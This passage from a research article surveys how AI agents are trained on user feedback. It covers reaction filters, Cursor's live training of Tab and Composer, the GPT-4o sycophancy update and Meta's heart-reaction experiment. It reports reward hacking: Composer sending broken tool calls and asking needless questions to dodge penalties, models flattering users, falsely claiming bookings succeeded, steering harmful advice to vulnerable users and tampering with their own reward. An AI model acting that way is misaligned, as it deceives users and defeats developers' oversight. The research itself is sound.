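Kongsilp built three versions. Version 1 was trained on 45,514 reactions, most with satisfaction labels from an existing collection of chats. It gave a verdict on 66% of unseen reactions from that collection, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. But it classified "Thank you so much for trying!" after a failure as full approval, with confidence above 0.9.

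This weakness did little harm at first, because the simulated user reacted plainly and said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. Four of the five agents reached 34 to 59 by day 14. The fifth never received a lesson and finished at 6. The reader accepted at most seven lessons per agent, compared with at least 247 for the oracle.

For version 2, the larger model Qwen3-32B labelled about 111,000 reactions from six public collections and wrote 4,728 difficult ones, including sarcasm and polite unhappiness. The reader learned to match Qwen3-32B's probabilities on a balanced sample. Kongsilp then chose the lowest confidence threshold at which the reader accepted no more than 3% of negative reactions. But when Kongsilp left one task type out of training and tested the reader on it, the reader accepted between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative reactions, depending on the type. The rate was highest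 for booking and ordering, the type most like shopping.

The next experiment also used a more realistic user, who sometimes thanked the agent for its effort and left, or moved on without comment. Three of the five agents fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57. In one of the failed runs, a shopper asked for men's loafers and the agent bought nothing. The shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader scored this conversation 100 with confidence 0.92, so the agent trained on a conversation in which it had failed to buy the loafers.

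Such errors were likely on the first night because the untrained agent rarely bought anything. The simulated user gave up in about half of the attempts that ended without a purchase, so roughly 12 of the first 30 attempts would end with the user giving up. Version 2 misread 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints, which implies about two false acceptances among those 12. The failed agents had each learned from one to three false acceptances. Counting each lesson once, however many steps it had, and training only after five new lessons reduced the damage, but two of five agents still collapsed.

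Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, which excludes silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort. It chooses a score only if the reaction passes this check. Kongsilp tested versions 2 and 3 on the same recorded reactions. Version 3 misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints, down from 15.8% with version 2, but it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

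This test was easier for version 3 than it looks. Kongsilp designed version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. The task is also hard for larger models. Even with the new guide, Qwen3-32B labelled as approval about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions it had written itself.

The table shows the average scores on day 14 in the experiments with each version. The self-judging agent could read the user's words.

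| Reader and simulated user | Oracle | Self-judging | Separate reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, plain user | 62.0 | 16.1 | 39.7 |
| Version 2, realistic user | 62.0 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Version 3, realistic user | 62.8 | 19 | 45.1 |

The average for version 3 combines four agents that scored 53 to 60 with one that scored 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Such accidents are rare at a false acceptance rate of 1%, but a company with thousands of separately trained agents would still see many.

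### Clean lessons that were too scarce

Kongsilp continued the version 3 runs to day 60. The four successful agents fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, while the oracle's agents still averaged 61.8. Failed attempts made up only 2% to 10% of the four agents' lessons, but the reader had accepted just 10% to 13% of their good attempts. That left them with about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the oracle's agents.

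Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the decline, because the version 1 agents kept their gains with even fewer lessons. But those runs ended on day 14, when the version 3 agents were also doing well. Limiting an oracle to two lessons a day would test the scarcity explanation more directly.

Repetition is another possible cause. The 150 stored examples correspond to about 40 to 50 lessons. At two lessons a day, an agent keeps training on the same lesson for more than three weeks, compared with about two days for the oracle's agents. Training repeatedly on old, increasingly off-policy lessons can make a model learn accidental details, even if every lesson is correct. Kongsilp's data can't show whether this happened, but an agent whose filter often abstains probably also needs to train less often.

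### Customers who cannot see the outcome

The WebShop user always knew whether the purchase was right, but the customer in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, never sees the database that the agent edits. Kongsilp ran 0.6B and 1.7B agents on τ²-bench for 30 days, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the customer. Each combination of model and judge was run three times. The agents trained on airline and retail tasks but not on telecom.

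Before any training, version 3 of the reader accepted 34 of 292 conversations, and 20 of the 34 were failures. It had read the customers correctly, but they had sincerely thanked the agent after it used the wrong payment method or broke a rule, because they had no way to notice these mistakes. During training, only 20% of the accepted lessons were successes.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed on day 0 and day 30.

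| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (not trained) | Lessons a day | Successes among lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, oracle | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.7B, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 0.6B, oracle | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 5.2 | 100% |
| 0.6B, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 2.4 | 20% |

The odds formula accounts for one of these results. Before training, the reader accepted 6% of airline successes and 30% of airline failures, so each round should multiply the odds of success by 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. A success rate of 25% would fall to about 6% after one round and 1% after two. The 1.7B agents fell to 2%.

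On retail tasks, the reader accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures, which should multiply the odds of success by about 8. The formula predicts a rise from 11% to 51% after one round, but the 1.7B agents ended at 3%. The drop from 11% to 3% is within the noise of such a small test, but the gap between 3% and the predicted 51% is too large to be noise. The formula also fails for the 0.6B agents, which stayed at 35% on airline tasks even though they too learned mostly from failures.

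One reason may be that the formula treats each domain separately, while the agent uses the same weights for both. Training on failed airline conversations could teach habits that also make retail conversations fail, such as thanking the customer before finishing the work. The acceptance rates are also rough estimates, because they come from only 34 accepted conversations by untrained models. But even with the domains combined, the formula still predicts too much success. An agent that reproduced its lessons exactly would succeed about 20% of the time, far more often than the 1.7B agents did on the tasks they practised. One of them completed 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days but under 1% in days 21 to 25, while its conversations grew longer.

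Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only if the user could check the result. Praise from the billing agent's developer would count if they had run the program on a faulty invoice, but praise from a customer who was told that a refund is on its way would not, because the customer can't confirm it yet.

### Correct lessons from too few kinds of task

The oracle made no mistakes on τ²-bench, yet the score of the 1.7B agents that learned from it fell from 23% to 13% across all test tasks. Most of the drop was on telecom tasks, where the score fell in all six of the oracle's runs, including those of the smaller model. Kongsilp didn't run an untrained control on this benchmark, so the comparison is only with each agent's starting score.

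About three-quarters of the oracle's lessons came from airline tasks, although the training set had more than twice as many retail tasks. A filter that keeps successes favours whatever the agent already does well. If a billing agent gets equal numbers of invoice fixes and database migrations, and succeeds at 90% of the fixes and 10% of the migrations, then 90% of its lessons will be about invoices. Training on those lessons may increase that share the next night. The lessons also favoured simpler behaviour, because a retail success in τ²-bench required 4 to 16 correct tool calls, while some airline tasks only required the agent to refuse a request.

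*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deciding separately for each skill whether to train on it. A skill is included if the agent has mastered it sufficiently or if a stronger model has provided enough successful demonstrations. A filter based on mastery alone would exclude the skills that most need practice. With Qwen3-8B, the full system achieved the best average on four of six benchmarks and the second-best on the other two, including WebShop. The system also retrieves stored experience and selects between adapters, so the skill rule explains only part of these results. The method requires known outcomes and a capable teacher, which a developer may have for some common tasks but not for every customer's software.

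### How closely failures predict collapse

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, the share of failures among an agent's lessons correlated at −0.81 with its final score. This is Kongsilp's most general evidence for keeping failures out of the lessons, but it is partly circular, because a collapsed agent produces almost only failures. The correlation also comes mainly from differences between judges. It weakens to −0.61 without the oracle's runs, and is weaker still among self-judging agents. The first-night comparison described earlier is better evidence, because all of those agents started at about the same level.

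Some of the self-judging agents' decline could also come from the retries and paired training that the oracle's agents didn't get. Kongsilp tested neither an oracle with retries nor a self-judge without them.

All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop one. Most conditions had only three to five runs, so a single collapse could change an average considerably. Models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters may also judge themselves less accurately than larger models do. The results are strong evidence that a few bad lessons can ruin a small agent early on, but weaker evidence about how quickly a large agent would decline.

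### Filters for larger agents

Experiments with larger coding agents also favour filtering, but with smaller effects. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 151,837 segments of real work by the OpenHands coding agent, each covering one user request. Only 4% had a label for how much of the agent's code survived in the final version. To make use of the rest, they had a language model mark each segment for up to 24 features, such as insufficient testing or user frustration. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both these features and how much of the code survived.

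Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B separately on three sets of 3,673 segments and tested each version on 500 software problems. The original model solved 46.6%. Training on random segments gave 46.2%, training on the critic's choices gave 47.8%, and training on segments whose code had survived completely gave 50.4%. The critic's gain over the original model was only six problems, which could be chance. The result for surviving code is more convincing and suggests that a real outcome, even a noisy one, is worth waiting for. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks predicted real outcomes no better than chance, so a developer can't assume that a critic that works on benchmarks will work in deployment.

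*Dockerless* (2026) uses a verifier that judges coding rollouts without setting up each project's software environment. The table compares three ways of choosing rollouts from a pool of 16,000, with scores on three sets of software problems.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| Random 4,000 | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| The verifier's top 4,000 | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |

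Training on all the rollouts never beat the original model. On SWE-bench Verified, training on the rollouts the verifier selected did about as well as training on 4,000 rollouts collected with full environments, which scored 60.0.

Choosing among successful rollouts can also help. *ClawTrack* (2026) graded the steps of about 20,000 rollouts from frontier models and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the 5,000 with the best process scores. Compared with training on 5,000 random successes, this raised Pass@3, which counts tasks solved at least once in three attempts, by 10 for a 14B model, 16 for a 30B model and 19 for an 80B model. The gain grew with model size, so careful selection seems to help larger models too. But the rollouts came from stronger models, and an agent that learns from its own work may have fewer good ones to choose from.

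A strict filter can also remove useful rollouts. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, raises the same concern as Riis about losing examples of recovery from problems such as failed installations and version conflicts. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) found that a 7B model learned most when trained on all the rollouts that reached a consistent answer, rather than only the best one. The variety of approaches may have helped, but the model also had more training data.

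### Agreement and confidence

If a model can attempt a task several times, developers can filter the attempts by whether their answers agree, without outside labels. This method fails when the majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

GRPO makes weak majorities especially dangerous. If a share f of attempts gives the most common answer and earns a reward of 1, each of those attempts is credited with

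√((1 − f) / f)

When half of the attempts give the most common answer, each of those attempts gets a credit of 1. When only an eighth do, each gets about 2.6, so the credit per attempt is largest when the most common answer is least reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the most common answer only if at least 37.5% of attempts give it and it leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, the method rewards no answer, but it can still penalise answers that are both rare and uncertain, where uncertainty is measured by how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

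With 32 attempts per question, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five benchmarks from 41.6% under ordinary majority voting to 49.3%. Most of the gain came from one benchmark where ordinary voting had caused a collapse. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average on two benchmarks was 29.0%, slightly above the 28.4% for *RESTRAIN* (2025), which penalises all attempts at a question when agreement is low. That penalty discourages the model from learning unreliable majority answers, but it can also penalise a rare correct answer.

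An agreement threshold can't filter out a mistake that the model confidently repeats. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained on competition problems for which its majority answers were almost always wrong. Its accuracy fell to zero while its attempts came to agree almost completely, so its wrong answers would have passed an agreement filter more easily as training continued. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) notes that the consistency filter used by Shafayat and colleagues only delayed collapse.

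A second view of the question can help. *Co-rewarding* rephrases each question and uses the answers to one version as labels for the other, which usually worked better than voting on both versions separately. *CoVerRL* (2026) has the model check the reasoning behind its majority answer and discards the question unless most of the checks are positive. But a model that checks its own reasoning may miss the kinds of errors it makes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

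Developers can also ask people for a few true labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, showed that removing the wrong majority labels was enough to stabilise training in three Qwen3 models. In practice, nobody knows which labels are wrong, so they trained a classifier to sort questions into three groups. The model learns from majority answers that seem reliable, people label the questions where a correction would change training most, and training skips the rest.

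They measure the value of a correction by comparing the credits that GRPO would assign with the true label and with the majority label:

‖A_true − A_majority‖

Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and two are correct. The distance between the majority-vote credits and the true credits is about 5.3. If the same five attempts agree but none of the eight is correct, the true credits are all zero and the distance is about 2.8. A label is more valuable in the first case because it also identifies good attempts to learn from. With true labels for 20% of the questions, the method consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels. A deployed agent usually makes only one attempt at a task, so there are no others to compare it with, but its developer could still ask people to judge the rollouts where a verdict would change training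 most.

### Novelty and estimated influence

Some filters select rollouts by how much the model is likely to learn from them instead of whether they succeeded. *SuRe* (2025) ranks training sequences by surprise, meaning how improbable they are under the model, to decide which to keep for replay. This can favour material that the model hasn't learned yet. But an unusual failure is also surprising, so surprise is useful only for choosing among rollouts already judged worth learning from.

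Influence methods estimate how training on an example would affect performance. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares each rollout's gradient with the average gradient of its batch and drops the rollout if the two point in opposing directions. Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 54.8% with this filter and 48.3% with ordinary GRPO. When the researchers reversed the reward rankings for 20% of the question groups, accuracy was 54.1% with the filter and 47.3% with ordinary GRPO.

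The method assumes that most rollouts in a batch push the model in a useful direction. That was reasonable in these experiments, but it would not have been for Kongsilp's customer-service agents, because 80% of their lessons were failures. The filter could have discarded the few successes because they differed from the majority.

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, replace the batch average with the gradient from a small set of trusted problems. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics after replacing the rewards for half of the problems with coin flips. Initially, only 17.8% of the problems their filter chose were corrupted, and the model averaged 44.4% on new tests, compared with 37.2% for random selection. With a common rule that prefers problems with a success rate near 50%, the model scored 15.2%. Over 80% of the problems that rule chose were corrupted, because coin-flip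 rewards also produce a success rate near 50%.

The method also helped when only 12% of the available problems were number puzzles, the task the researchers wanted to improve. A small mathematics model trained with the method solved 34.0% of the test puzzles, compared with 10.4% after random selection. Estimating the gradients added about 65% to the computation needed for training. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains that such estimates take a lot of computation in reinforcement learning because they usually require new rollouts. The trusted set must also resemble the work the agent will do, but it can be small. With ten trusted puzzles instead of 100, the model still solved 32.7%.

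## Turning user behaviour into a numerical reward

Filtering only determines whether a rollout enters the training data. A numerical reward lets training use every rollout, because the reward's sign determines whether the agent's actions become more or less likely, and its size determines by how much. If a developer deletes the billing agent's fix, training can make the agent less likely to repeat what it did.

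Somebody then has to decide how many points to add for a kept edit, how many to subtract for a deleted one and how to score an edit when the user doesn't react. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent Based Development Tools* summarises a 2025 discussion in which Cursor's team considered signals such as whether users accept an edit, keep the code in the project, switch to another model or abandon the product. The team was wary of thumbs up and down, which over-represent users who click such buttons.

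### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

One way to avoid showing bad suggestions is to filter them with a separate model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* cites Parth Thakkar's 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot. Copilot used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it trained the model with a policy gradient.

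Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if users have at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts the suggestion, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows those suggestions and withholds the rest. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one.

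If users accept 40 out of 100 similar suggestions, the total reward is 40 × 0.75 − 60 × 0.25 = 15, so training makes such suggestions more likely even though users rejected most of them. If users accept only 10, the total is −15 and training makes the suggestions less likely. Showing nothing then becomes more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

A filter that kept only accepted suggestions would work like a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for everything else. The expected reward for showing a suggestion would be p, the probability that the user accepts it. Since p is never below 0, the reward for showing nothing, the model would learn to suggest something every time. The model learns to withhold suggestions only because the actual reward penalises rejections.

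Choosing these numbers also means judging that, for users, one good suggestion makes up for three bad ones. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. Without some credit for size, a model could probably raise its acceptance rate by offering only trivial completions.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users gained mainly from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

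Because the policy gradient requires on-policy data, Cursor released each new version to users and collected their reactions before the next update. Each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. On-policy training also tends to do less damage to a model's other abilities, as the experiments on forgetting showed.

### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder to train this way because it takes many actions before the user reacts. Cursor nevertheless uses a similar method, which it calls real-time RL. Jackson and colleagues describe the cycle in their report on Composer:

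1. The Cursor editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to change all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
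5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle can start again.

One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older, off-policy data would increase the risk of strengthening a behaviour past the point where it helps. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. If users keep 70% of edits made in one style and 71% in another, it takes roughly 17,000 edits in each style before the expected difference is twice its standard error. A product with few users couldn't collect that many in five hours.

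Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without the number of users or a margin of error. The faster responses may explain part of the drop in dissatisfaction. If the reward also includes kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups, the first two figures partly measure how well the model learned to increase its reward, rather than how much its work improved.

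Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a later account by people who worked on the next version, makes more modest claims for live training. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls it "pretty inefficient", partly because processors sit idle while Cursor waits for new data. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for the training, adds that live training can't compare repeated attempts at one task. Mistakes also do more harm, because a bad rollout in the product spoils somebody's work, while one in a simulation only wastes some computing time.

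People also won't use a poor model long enough to provide feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulations first, then uses live training to improve a model that is already good. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal.

More recent announcements emphasise simulated tasks. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes a model built with SpaceXAI in July, whose training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of them from developers' work with agents. Its reinforcement learning took place in constructed environments, and neither announcement mentions live training on users' reactions. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026) summarises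 a talk in which a Cursor engineer still described learning from user feedback as one of the company's two training loops, but Cursor expected the biggest speedups from the other, which consists of better evaluations and harder tasks.

SpaceX completed its acquisition of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

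### Discarding a rollout can reward it

During live training, Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

A simple example shows why training would produce this. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds at 20% of a certain kind of task. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A discarded rollout doesn't change the weights, so it has the same effect as a reward of 0. If the agent sends a broken call with probability q, and a single log-odds controls this probability, the average update to the log-odds is proportional to

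q(1 − q) × (0 − (−0.6)) = 0.6q(1 − q)

This is positive, so broken calls become more common. If the agent succeeded 80% of the time, a real attempt would earn 0.6 on average and the update would be negative, making broken calls less common. Broken calls therefore increase on hard tasks, where the agent most needs to learn from its failures.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a reward of −1 for a broken call changes the factor from 0.6 to −0.4, so broken calls become rarer. A reward of −0.5 would not be enough, because a broken call would still score higher than the average real attempt.

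The same problem can arise with any rule for dropping rollouts. When rewards can be negative, dropping a failed rollout removes the penalty it would otherwise receive. If the training method first subtracts an average reward, dropping a rollout has the same effect as giving it that average.

A training team may discard a rollout for many innocent reasons, such as a crash, a timeout, a missing user reply or an uncertain verdict from a judge. Dropping rollouts at random does no harm, but the agent's behaviour affects most of these conditions. If the billing agent's rollouts count only when the developer replies, then after a poor fix the agent gains by ending with a message that discourages a reply. A rising share of discarded rollouts on difficult tasks would be a warning sign.

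### Asking questions to avoid risky edits

The second case involved the part of Composer's reward that depended on its edits. When Composer asked a clarifying question, it wrote no code and couldn't be penalised for any, so it learned to postpone risky edits by asking questions. This incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then modified the reward.

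Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a program gets nothing from a series of questions. Cursor still wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the reward can't penalize every question.

One option is to give the agent a small penalty for each question. With Tab's numbers and a penalty of 0.1, the agent would make an edit when p − 0.25 is greater than −0.1, that is, when the chance that the user accepts the edit is above 15%. If the penalty is too high, the agent guesses when it should ask. The right penalty depends on how much a question annoys the user and how much damage a wrong edit does, and neither appears in a record of accepted edits.

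### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on user feedback was an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users rather than giving them good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

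OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a modest new reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, flattery scores higher when

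0.4w > 0.2(1 − w)

Once w exceeds one third, training favours flattery and continues to strengthen it. At lower weights, training still favours honesty and the new signal may seem harmless.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI's account was an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

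OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs up and down, so the test probably had the same flaw as the reward, in that a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

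### Training a chatbot to get heart reactions

Meta ran a more controlled version of this experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 70B to get more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that a chatbot would keep more users by getting more hearts.

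Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model to predict the probability of one, using a million examples rebalanced so that 10% had hearts. They then combined this probability with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The table shows how the two versions trained for hearts compared with the baseline.

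| Version | Weight of heart reward | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The moderate version's true increase is statistically uncertain and could be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions.

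The word "bye" became more common because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward also led both trained versions of Meta's chatbot to ask about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, whereas Composer's reward led it to ask more.

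Before this training, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But nobody had trained those versions to raise its score. A measure can rank such models accurately and still have flaws that a model will learn to exploit when trained on it. The predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Removing some of the unsafe examples from its training data barely helped with the refusals.

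Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying different weights and preferring the moderate version. They also suggest using the heart reward only when an answer scores high enough on helpfulness. With a weighted sum, enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, as long as unhelpful answers can't get high scores from the helpfulness model.

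Another option is to remove the predictor and train on reactions directly. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes doing this for a video recommender with a large user base. Direct feedback raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% for a reward model. The report argues that direct feedback reduces reward hacking because it reflects users' real preferences. Removing the predictor does eliminate its errors, but it can't correct a gap between what people watch and what they would want on reflection.

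### Manipulating users for better feedback

Feedback can teach a model to deceive people, as well as to irritate them by saying goodbye too often. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It used KTO, the method Liu and colleagues had tried on praise and complaints, and collected new conversations with the latest model before each round of training.

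In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly if told about it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to act as if it hadn't tried yet. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. The same false claims of success appear in customer-service rollouts, but here the model learned them from user feedback. In other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted approval for them. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

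Most real users wouldn't reward such answers, but that may not prevent the problem. In one experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-style conversations gave positive feedback to harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful advice mainly to them.

Suppose harmful advice gets a reward of 1 from vulnerable users, who make up 2% of all users, and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the average reward is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training suppresses the advice. If it can, the reward for giving the advice to vulnerable users is 1. When there are fewer vulnerable users, the model has fewer of these conversations to learn from, but the same behaviour still gets the highest reward in them.

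Williams and colleagues then used GPT-4o mini to filter out conversations that seemed harmful. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking at all, which GPT-4o mini was less likely to detect. As with Composer's broken tool calls, the rule for excluding data affected what the model learned. Treating the rejected conversations as negative examples didn't solve the problem either. None of the filtering methods was clearly best, and a negative example works only if the reviewer detects the bad behaviour.

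The harm was also hard to detect afterwards. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of it.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of the settings was unrealistic. The results show what training can do when feedback rewards harm, but not how often real users give such feedback.

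### Users who manipulate the feedback

People can also use feedback to change a model on purpose. Williams and colleagues list malicious users among the reasons feedback may mislead, and warn that a user could train a model to behave harmfully only when it sees that user's profile. Users who don't intend harm can also push a model in a bad direction. In Liu and colleagues' data, users praised a chatbot for complying with improper requests.

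Rare feedback is easier to manipulate. If one message in a thousand receives a heart, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts. A group that added 100 hearts to one kind of answer would supply about 9% of the positive examples. Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in their data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. A company could also limit how much each account contributes, but this wouldn't stop a group with many accounts.

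### Whether reward hacking spreads to other tasks

A model that learns to exploit one reward may also behave badly where that reward doesn't apply. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour consistently carried over between variations of the same setting, such as advice about different harmful acts, and often to quite different settings. They cite similar results by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who trained models on deliberately flawed rewards. They also cite Denison and colleagues, who found that models progressed from flattery to tampering with their own reward only very rarely, and only after a carefully designed sequence of training tasks.

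The training also affected how the model explained itself. Williams and colleagues let a model trained on therapy-style conversations write private reasoning before it answered, which it hadn't done during training. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This makes written reasoning less useful for finding the problem, since a reviewer might see only apparent concern for the user. The examples come from small models in simulated conversations, but they suggest that a flaw in one product's reward may affect more than the behaviour the reward measures.

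### Whether real users expose reward hacking sooner

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people using a product are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

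This argument is persuasive when users notice the fault and their reaction reaches the developer as a complaint. For example, a programmer who sees a useless code suggestion rejects it at once. Real use also exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days of its full release, after internal tests had missed it.

But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Users in the GPT-4o A/B test liked the flawed model, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it. In Meta's experiment, the version with the most obvious reward hacking also received the most hearts. These reactions gave the developers reason to continue, and researchers found the problem instead by reading the chatbot's answers and counting a word that the reward didn't measure.

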